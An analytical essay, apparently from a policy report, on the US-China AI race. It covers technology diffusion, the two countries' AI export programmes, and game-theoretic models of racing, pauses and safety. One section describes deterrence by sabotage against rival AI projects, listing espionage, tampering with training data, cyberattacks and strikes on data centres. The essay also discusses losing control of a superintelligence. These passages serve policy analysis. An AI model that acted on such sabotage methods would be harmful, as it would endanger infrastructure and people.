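Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including one to bring AI into the economy. Ding's historical research suggests that this one matters most. He studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and depend on further inventions in those industries. Ding (2024) argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that the countries that rose during past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread such technologies most widely, whether or not they had invented them.

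In the late 1700s, Britain developed a process that made wrought iron cheap. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports, and the process did little for growth until about 1815, after it had led to precision machining and wider use of iron machinery. Between 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain, although Britain, France and Germany were all stronger in science and made very sophisticated machine tools. American companies used machine tools in almost every branch of industry to make interchangeable parts.

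In the Stanford HAI interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), Ding attributes the American success largely to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers. Germany produced plenty, but they concentrated on theory and had weak links to industry. The United States founded universities in every state and taught many of their students practical engineering. Similarly, electricity raised productivity only alongside better power generation, reorganised factories and new household appliances.

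China looked weak by this standard. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, sorted the indicators in a United Nations innovation index into those that measure invention and those that measure the spread of technology. China's average world rank was 13.8 for invention, close to 11.9 for the United States, but 47.2 for spread, against 26.9 for the United States. Ding blames China's slow adoption of cloud computing partly on its censorship and data rules, which make it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services, and partly on state-owned companies' reluctance to store their data elsewhere.

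The rankings date from 2020, and China can change quickly. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that Chinese language models trailed by years, and the gap is now about three months. But the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026) reports that the economist Martin Chorzempa also doubts that China is as far ahead in using AI as many people assume.

The spread of AI could matter more than a short lead. Suppose new technology makes an economy grow 3 percent a year. If every advance arrives three months late, the economy is at any given time less than 1 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been. If the advances arrive on time but the economy uses them badly and grows only 2 percent a year, it will be about 18 percent poorer after 20 years.

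The calculation assumes ordinary growth. If AI speeds up research enough to make growth explosive, three months could be worth a great deal. Ding warned the Senate that his theory has less bearing on military power, where having a weapon first may be decisive. His research therefore weakens the economic case for a large lead in models much more than it weakens the military case.

It also makes the economic contest look less zero-sum. A Chinese factory that adopts AI doesn't stop an American factory from doing so, and countries benefit from each other's inventions. Ding cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. Differences in growth can still shift the balance of power, but a government can improve its own position by training engineers and helping small businesses, without holding other countries back.

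### How fast AI is spreading

AI may spread faster than machine tools or electricity did. It reaches people through phones and internet connections they already have, and it can write some of the software a business needs to use it. About one in six people worldwide used generative AI in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT launched, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. Microsoft's figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8% of working-age people, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

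| | Working-age people who used generative AI |
|---|---|
| **Singapore** | 64.3% |
| **South Korea** | 40.6% |
| **United States** | 33.0% |
| **Global North (mostly richer countries)** | 28.8% |
| **Japan** | 24.7% |
| **World** | 18.8% |
| **Global South (mostly poorer countries)** | 16.2% |

The United States makes the best models but ranks only 21st in the share of people who use AI, which supports Kahl's claim that building the best models and getting people to use AI are separate races. Microsoft, which sells AI, estimates these shares from usage data for its own products, adjusted for differences such as internet access, so they are probably least reliable where few people use its software.

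In 2022 Ding said that AI's effect on national productivity might take four decades to appear. That estimate now looks too long, but the adoption figures don't show that he was wrong about the general pattern. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, so someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as an engineer who uses it all day. Reorganising work around electricity took decades, and a count of users doesn't measure that kind of change.

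### China's offer

China's government has adopted something close to Ding's view, with an AI Plus plan that aims to spread AI throughout the economy. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* connects the plan to Xi's campaign for "new quality productive forces", his term for growth driven by technology, which he wants to feature prominently in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Beijing would have a pressing domestic reason to do this even if the United States had no AI, because China's productivity growth has slowed. By one estimate that Ding cites, it fell from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after it.

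China's main advantage abroad is price, since customers can run its open-weight models without paying the developer. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese models compete on the world market despite their political restrictions. Those restrictions are unlikely to matter to a customer who wants help with spreadsheets or computer code. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites usage on OpenRouter, where software developers buy access to many companies' models, as evidence that restricting chips has not kept China far behind. But developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily and tend to watch prices closely, so they are probably more willing than a bank or a ministry to try a Chinese model.

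DeepSeek is most popular with the public in countries where American companies are weak or absent. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) puts its estimated market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, while few people use it in North America or Europe. In many places it is the default chatbot on phones made by Huawei and other Chinese companies. The high shares come from countries where American products are hard to get, so they are weak evidence of which product people would choose if they had both. Belarus and Cuba also have few AI users, so a large share of either market is a small number of people.

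China is also building an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with its headquarters in the city. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil and Serbia, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

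Such broad aims could lead to training courses for civil servants or shared technical standards, but they could also achieve very little. Hosting the organisation in Shanghai may give China influence over its staff and agenda. Membership lets poorer countries join discussions that American companies and the US government might otherwise dominate. The organisation is more likely to help Chinese companies meet customers than to impose Chinese rules on anyone.

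### America's offer

The United States plans to sell AI to other countries as a package. In July 2025, on the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump ordered the creation of an export programme in which groups of companies offer a "full stack" of chips and other hardware, data services, models, security and applications. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes the programme as a largely overlooked part of the plan. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reports that companies submitted 78 applications. Commerce Department official David Fogel said this was three times as many as expected and called the programme "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

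On 16 November 2026 the department chose the first 33 groups. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Buyers of these packages get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. The software company Salesforce, for example, is offering its cloud system, data management and AI agents that can run on its own models or other companies'.

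The department issued its rule on remote access to chips the same day, so it made chips harder to buy in five countries while promising quicker decisions to customers who choose an approved American package. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) had already described American policy as a "dual-track approach" of restricting chips and exporting packages. A buyer can see the two tracks as a single demand to choose an American supplier.

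The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, had more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports with billions in EXIM*. But the largest AI deals are with countries that hardly need a loan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement in late November to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips.

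Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the US government to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that industry would make anyway. Companies would probably have pursued Qatar without the programme, for example. Winter-Levy and Tawil object that applicants choose the markets and that foreign governments worried about dependence have little say. Companies looking for profit will start with rich countries, but cheap Chinese models appeal most in poor ones.

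### Indonesia, a customer of both

Indonesia has reasons to deal with both the United States and China. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would invest $1.7 billion in cloud and AI services there, and Alibaba has run data centres in the country since 2018. Indonesia is a founding member of the organisation in Shanghai. It is also one of the five countries for which the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires chip licences.

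Suppose an Indonesian ministry wants an AI system to answer the public's tax questions. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how rivalry divides the gains.

| | American system | Chinese system |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to the ministry** | 100 | 90 |
| **Cost to the supplier** | 40 | 20 |
| **Total gain from the sale** | 60 | 70 |

If both companies compete for the contract, the American one can cut its price to 40, leaving the ministry a gain of 60. The Chinese company must offer the ministry the same gain, so it can charge at most 30, and it wins the contract with a profit of 10. The contest is close to zero-sum for the two companies, since only one can win, but the ministry gets six-sevenths of the total benefit.

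If Washington persuades Indonesia to exclude Chinese suppliers, the American company can charge almost 100, and nearly all of the ministry's gain becomes the company's profit. The total gain also falls from 70 to 60, because the ministry is using the more expensive system when the cheaper one did the job almost as well. Excluding the American company instead would similarly help the Chinese one, which could then charge almost 90.

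Lock-in can have a similar effect without any ban. Once the ministry has trained its staff and written its other software to fit the Chinese system, switching might cost 25. The supplier can then raise its price from 30 to 55 before the ministry has any reason to leave, and the ministry's gain falls from 60 to 35. An open-weight model limits this danger, because nobody can raise the price of a copy the ministry already has. The danger is greater when chips, models, security and applications come as a package, because the ministry may have to replace them all at once.

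Indonesia would also lose some of its independence under lock-in, because it could no longer turn to a second supplier if Washington refused a chip licence or Beijing withdrew a service. IMD, a Swiss business school, describes the American strategy as an attempt to make the world dependent on American code.

Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, sees a different benefit in American exports. He wants the United States to win markets through mutually beneficial deals while China is still increasing its chip production, which might settle the AI race through spheres of influence instead of war. That would be better than war, but a country inside a sphere of influence loses the second supplier whose competition made its first deal so favourable.

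American companies benefit from rivalry as well. Airbnb, like Perplexity, has built on a Chinese model. Its chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's customer service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. An Indonesian company that runs Moonshot's Kimi on Nvidia chips in an American-owned data centre would be a customer of both countries. Sacks defines victory as a world running on the American technology stack, and by that definition it is hard to say which country has won this customer. The American companies would get most of the money, and the Chinese company would get a user who may build further products on its model.

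### When a cheaper model is good enough

The American system was worth 10 more to the ministry but cost 20 more to supply. A better system wins a customer only when its extra value exceeds its extra cost. For finding weaknesses in a bank's software, the American system might be worth 100 and the Chinese one only 60. The American company would win that contract and could make a profit of 20. A three-month lead is therefore worth a lot to customers with difficult problems but very little to those who only need email translated.

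The market may split along these lines, as Kahl expects. American companies would earn most of the revenue from demanding customers, which would help pay for their next models, while Chinese companies would have more users. The boundary would keep moving, because difficult tasks become routine once Chinese models can do them, while better American models make new tasks possible. A longer lead would give American companies more time to profit from each new ability before cheaper rivals matched it, but it wouldn't raise the price customers would pay for older abilities.

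The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, argues that the United States needs more electricity and manufacturing as well as good models, and must get companies and workers to use the technology. Otherwise, he warns, China might do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint. A country that makes most of the world's robots and machines can put a good-enough model in every one it exports.

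To compete for customers who don't need the most advanced AI, the United States and its allies would have to offer something besides quality. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends packages of different sizes, because offering only whole data centres would exclude many developing countries. Since 30 November, American companies have been able to apply for support for single deals without offering the full stack, which partly meets that recommendation. IFP also wants the programme to favour cloud services that American companies run themselves, especially in countries that are not close allies. This would make it harder to divert chips to China, but it would make customers more dependent on a company that could cut off the service.

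An open-weight model would avoid that problem, but the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is well behind Kimi. Better American open models would give foreign customers a copy that nobody could withdraw, but Chinese companies could use them too, and they might take business from the American companies that sell access to closed models. Allies could also help. European, Japanese and South Korean companies could supply models, memory, equipment or finance, so that customers did not depend on Washington alone.

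Foreign buyers have reason to want protection against losing access to American AI. Washington has temporarily restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's most powerful models, and a government planning a hospital system can't rule out that it will do so again. The United States could make American AI more attractive by offering contracts that guarantee service through a trade dispute, but Washington would have to give up some of the power over its customers that makes a large market share strategically valuable.

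## Two models of how rivals respond to a lead

Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to make AI safer, because developers who are well ahead can slow down and check their work. But their ability to do this depends on how the country behind responds. If it takes fewer precautions to catch up, a longer lead gives the leader more time to be careful. If it is instead willing to attack the leader's project, a longer lead becomes dangerous once the follower feels threatened enough to do so.

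### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is how fast it could go if it took no precautions.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*.
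3. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

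Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of just under *s* − *D*, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

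*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing, which is *D*/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

| Leader's safety level | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.2** | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Lead of 0.4** | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Halving enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. The follower could overtake by choosing a level just below 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to the follower (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by overtaking.

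Strictly, *D*/*e* is an upper limit on the leader's safety level. If the follower took no precautions, the leader would have to reduce its safety level to *D*, however low the enmity, because a more cautious leader would lose. Lower enmity therefore makes a higher safety level possible, while a longer lead guarantees it. Taking no precautions would be reckless, since the follower's own victory would certainly be a disaster, but the leader has to be confident that its rival will be more sensible before choosing a safety level above *D*.

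Only the follower's enmity matters in this derivation, because the leader wants to win whatever it thinks of its rival. While the United States is ahead, its room for caution depends on how badly Beijing expects to fare after an American victory, not on American fears of a China-led world. A policy that lengthens the lead but frightens Beijing may therefore not improve safety. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while Chinese enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the safety level stays at 0.4. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI would reduce Chinese enmity, but his support for weakening autocracies from the inside would increase it.

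### What a lead of some months would buy

In this formula, *D* is the lead divided by the extra time a completely safe project would take compared with a reckless one. A *D* of 1 is long enough for the leader to take every precaution and still finish ahead of a rival that takes none. The table assumes the extra time is 24 months, so a *D* of 1 is a 24-month lead.

| Probability that the leader's AI is safe | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
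|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 3 months** | 13% | 25% |
| **Lead of 12 months** | 50% | 100% |
| **Lead of 24 months** | 100% | 100% |

On this assumption, today's three-month lead adds little safety, and Anthropic's target would add a great deal. But if complete safety took five years to achieve, even a 24-month lead would allow only a 40 percent chance of safety at maximum enmity. Nobody knows how long it would actually take, and Tegmark doubts that a reliable method of control will exist in time.

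A lead longer than the leader needs for complete safety adds no further safety, so at an enmity of 0.5, a 12-month lead is as safe as a 24-month one. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the leader spends its whole lead on precautions, since its only other goal is to win. A company that wants to sell its next model sooner, or a government that wants to be further ahead in military technology, may spend much less of its lead on precautions.

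### More teams and more information

The danger also depends on the number of teams and what they know about one another. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to a case where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

| Probability of disaster | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
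|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams know nobody's capability** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| **Each team knows everyone's** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than corner-cutting, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, if capability can vary ten times as much as in the table and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

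The teams are safest when neither knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that thinks it might already be winning has a reason not to endanger its victory, whereas teams that know they are level can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race. This result seems to favor secrecy only because the model has each team choose its safety level once, without being able to respond to the other.

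### Rivals that can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own AI improves and fall at a rate *β* as its rival's AI improves. They wrote the model for companies but think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

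| Level of danger | Stable outcomes | Example: *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)** | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| **Between the two limits** | Racing or holding back | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Above (1 − *g*)*α*** | Holding back | Above 1 |

When the firms hold back, the leader gives up its whole lead by stopping or slowing until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. In the middle range, the leader does this only if it expects the follower to hold back later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down gets a payoff of 0.340 if its rival never does, compared with 0.345 from racing. If safety research is too far behind at the start, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

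In this model, rivalry over profits can make restraint easier, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity always makes the race more dangerous. When *β* is larger, more of each firm's gain comes at the other's expense, and restraint becomes stable at a lower level of danger. If *β* were as large as *α*, equal progress by both firms would leave their profits unchanged, so they would risk disaster for no gain. Rivals can therefore have a strong reason to slow down together even when the rewards are close to zero-sum.

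Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy is harmful when rivals can respond to each other. If a firm can hide its best model, it can build a large lead before its rival notices, so it has more reason to break an understanding. In the middle range, restraint survives only if the rival notices quickly. METR found that the recent speed-up at Anthropic was clearer in models the company had not released, so slow detection is a practical problem.

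Fear of a disaster can prevent a race only if the risk is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two careful players earn 59 each, while a reckless player facing a careful one earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. If neither player ever changes its approach, mutual caution is stable only when recklessness carries a disaster risk of at least 52 percent, while mutual recklessness remains stable up to 92 percent. In the experiment, falling behind made development less safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that loses the race does no harm, but in reality a trailing country could cause an accident with a dangerous system of its own.

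### How long a leader could stop

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a country could pause its AI development before its rival drew level. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn and slows down. Gan's formula for the time to catch up, in its simplest version, is

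*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is how much faster it progresses by learning than by its own research when the leader stops. If *δ* is 0.133 and *u* is 3.9, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, although it was only six months behind.

Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and worked backwards to find that learning from the leader would have to supply about four-fifths of the follower's progress. The formula is still useful for comparing leads. With the same *δ*, a follower only three months behind would have to do most of its own research, and it would catch up in slightly under four months. Preventing distillation could therefore help in two ways, by lengthening the lead and by making each month of it take longer to close during a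 pause.

In Gan's main example, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months to work on safety, and 27 percent if both do. The pauses reduce the risk so much partly because Gan started from the AI Futures Project's pessimistic figure of 75 percent for a single country racing at full speed. He also assumed that the first country to build AI better than the best human experts in every field would end the danger from the other country's project, perhaps by intervening against it. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79 percent instead of 7 percent, because the follower later finishes its own dangerous system.

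A pause also becomes harder to maintain over time, because computing power keeps growing while both countries wait, and a follower that broke the agreement would catch up with the leader sooner. Gan's 12-month catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. In an example with invented payoffs, inspections can sustain an agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never begins.

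AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a longer delay. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the proposed agreement a "verified slowdown". The agreement includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's basic example could sustain, so it would need cheaper inspections, quicker responses or binding commitments to safety research.

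### The race between American companies

Armstrong and colleagues' formula uses the leader's lead over its nearest rival. The three companies with the strongest public models are all American, so the leading laboratory's nearest rival is another American laboratory. A national lead over China therefore improves safety only if the race among American companies slows too. Suppose China is 24 months behind, complete safety takes 24 months, and the best American company is one month ahead of the next. At an enmity of 1, the formula gives only a 4 percent chance of safety. American companies probably mind each other's success less than rival governments do, but even at an enmity of 0.25 the chance is only 17 percent.

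Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race among companies. In the model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering behind new models to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 percent. The comparison shows how much companies might slow down if none of them could win by hurrying. It isn't evidence that they will take only 18 months, because Gan fitted the model to produce that figure.

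One company's restraint achieves much less, because its competitors slow down only partly in response. In September 2026, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to safety controls and audits in an accord with the White House. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In his model, even requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce the risk only from 75 to 54 percent.

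Washington would therefore have to limit the speed of all the leading American companies at once, and its lead over China would determine how long it could do so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several leading laboratories in several countries. Gan warns that acting alone could increase the total risk, because some domestic rules slow development most near the end, when the systems are most powerful, and China could catch up then if it is still racing.

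### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that fears losing the race could also try to stop the leader, and it would most fear the leader gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any government seeking such an advantage should expect sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invests in AI and defence companies. When the paper was published, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI laboratories and the American military.

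Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival has cause to act whether the project succeeds or fails. If the leader loses control of a superintelligence, every country is in danger. If the leader keeps control, it could use the system to find the rival's nuclear submarines, disable the rival's infrastructure or build a missile defence. They conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War threat of nuclear retaliation.

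The rival would have several ways to attack, each more serious than the last:

1. It spies on the developers.
2. It secretly damages the project, for instance by tampering with training data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power supply over the internet.
4. It bombs them.
5. It attacks or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

This threat can restrain a project's owner only if a rival can see the project, reach it and convince the owner that an attack would follow. Hendrycks and colleagues think all three conditions already hold, or nearly so. A project of this size would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and hackers could read most companies' internal messages by exploiting a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or the messaging program Slack. No existing defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building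 one underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

To make deterrence credible, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which actions would provoke which response, so that neither side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, and holding inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only running a chatbot.

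They write that they are describing a situation and not advocating attacks, and they don't want the standoff to last forever. In the meantime, countries would compete in chips, drones and the use of AI, and grow richer. Later, countries could develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits. This arrangement allows a qualitative edge, but it rules out the maximum-lead doctrine if the largest possible lead that doctrine seeks includes a decisive one.

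### Objections to the sabotage model

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that threats of sabotage would stop gradual progress. A rival that would attack a crash programme to build superintelligence might not attack over one more improved model, yet a series of such models could also lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by identifying the step that should cause most alarm, which is AI research that no longer needs people. But they distinguish this from research that AI merely assists, and that distinction is already hard to apply. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI helping with research, and Beijing couldn't easily tell from the outside when that help had become full automation.

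Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if laboratories learned to resist hackers, leaving missiles as the only means of attack, the situation would be dangerously unstable. To see why, suppose China puts the harm from American domination, or from an American system out of control, at 100. A cyberattack has a 60 percent chance of preventing that harm and would bring retaliation that China puts at 5, so it is worthwhile once the chance of the harm exceeds about 8 percent. A missile strike has a 90 percent chance of success, but China puts its harm at 60 because it could start a war, so it is worthwhile only above about 67 percent. If good security rules out the cyberattack, China has no worthwhile response until the chance of the harm passes 67 percent, when it has reason to risk a war.

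Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments should keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage and formally agree not to fortify them. This is hard to combine with protecting model weights from theft, because the same security measures stop both thieves and saboteurs. To do both, a company would have to be secure enough to stop criminals and terrorists but not the Chinese state. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend roughly that level, while Anthropic has strong reason to aim higher because it wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

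Covert attacks also make weak threats. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides sabotage. But a country that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault learns nothing about the attacker's resolve, and it may also blame a rival for a real fault. Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks could leave a country unaware of how weak it had become, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

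The political scientist James Fearon questions whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If he is right, China could fall well behind and still be able to retaliate, so it would have much less reason to attack, and an American lead would be safer but less valuable. But a government might not believe him in a crisis, and Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make it quick to attack.

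There is little public evidence to settle the matter. The American lead has survived a year of very fast progress without any publicly known Chinese attack on a major AI project. Beijing may not believe that superintelligence is close, or it may think it can close a three-month gap. It may also have acted without anyone noticing.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman give a similar warning without relying on sabotage to keep the peace. They start from the assumptions of people who want a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. These people assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, the programme is a trap.

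Superintelligence could give such an advantage only if it arrived very suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals would see it coming and either copy it or interfere. But sudden progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system strong enough to defeat every army.

The leader also faces a dilemma over spying. The United States loses its lead if China can steal the research, but if China can't, it may attack while it still has the chance. Tight security could make this worse by concentrating the project in a few places that one strike could destroy. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race for very powerful AI in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

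They see only three ways for a crash programme to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might believe it could still win, but in that case the race would be too close for the United States to spare any time for safety, which was supposed to be the purpose of the lead.

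This dilemma leaves out some possibilities. Spies might steal enough to reassure Beijing but not enough for it to catch up, and a government facing likely but not certain defeat might still prefer waiting to war. A gradual lead could also be large enough to matter without making anyone helpless. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against a sprint to superintelligence but much weaker against an American lead in general, which they treat as a separate aim.

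Katzke and Futerman disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about how to prevent the sprint. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. Katzke and Futerman think the shared danger will be governments' main reason to comply, as in a stag hunt, and that inspectors mainly need to give each side enough confidence to start cooperating. They expect inspection to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024. Companies now use AI products to help build the next generation, so a project that leads to superintelligence might look much like an ordinary commercial one.

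### How large a lead is safe?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead never makes things worse. It lets the leader take more precautions until it can take them all, and any lead beyond that makes no difference. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a lead becomes dangerous once it threatens to become decisive. Together, the two models imply that a safe lead must be long enough to leave time for safety, but not so long that the rival won't tolerate it.

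The table again assumes that developing AI with complete safety takes 24 months longer than developing it recklessly, so the necessary lead is 24 months multiplied by the follower's enmity. The lead at which the follower would attack is invented, but it is reasonable to expect a less hostile follower to tolerate a longer lead.

| Follower's enmity | Lead needed for complete safety | Lead that provokes an attack | Safe lead |
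|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 24 months | 12 months | None |
| **0.5** | 12 months | 18 months | 12 to 18 months |
| **0.25** | 6 months | 24 months | 6 to 24 months |

If enmity is high enough, no lead is safe, because any lead long enough for the leader to take all the precautions it needs would also provoke an attack. With less enmity, the leader needs less time and the follower tolerates a longer lead. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months could be about right, too long or too short, depending on how China regards an American victory. The larger problem is that the lead in Anthropic's good scenario is still growing in 2028, so it could exceed any upper limit on a safe lead.

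A country could reduce both dangers by using its lead to slow down and test its systems. It would be less likely to lose control of them, and its rival would come closer and so be less tempted to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States would benefit from convincing rivals that it is holding back, because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging. Washington would have to show that its companies, as well as its armed forces, were holding back. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers connected the company's abilities with those of the United States more broadly.

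Rivals can only respond to restraint they can see, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that teams take more risks when they know exactly how close the race is. Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by reporting whether a country has kept to a limit without revealing how good its models are. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory is building a forbidden system. Each government would want to know who had trained the inspector, and nobody has yet shown that two hostile governments would trust one.

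## The American edge over the Soviet Union: offsets, multiple warheads and the hotline

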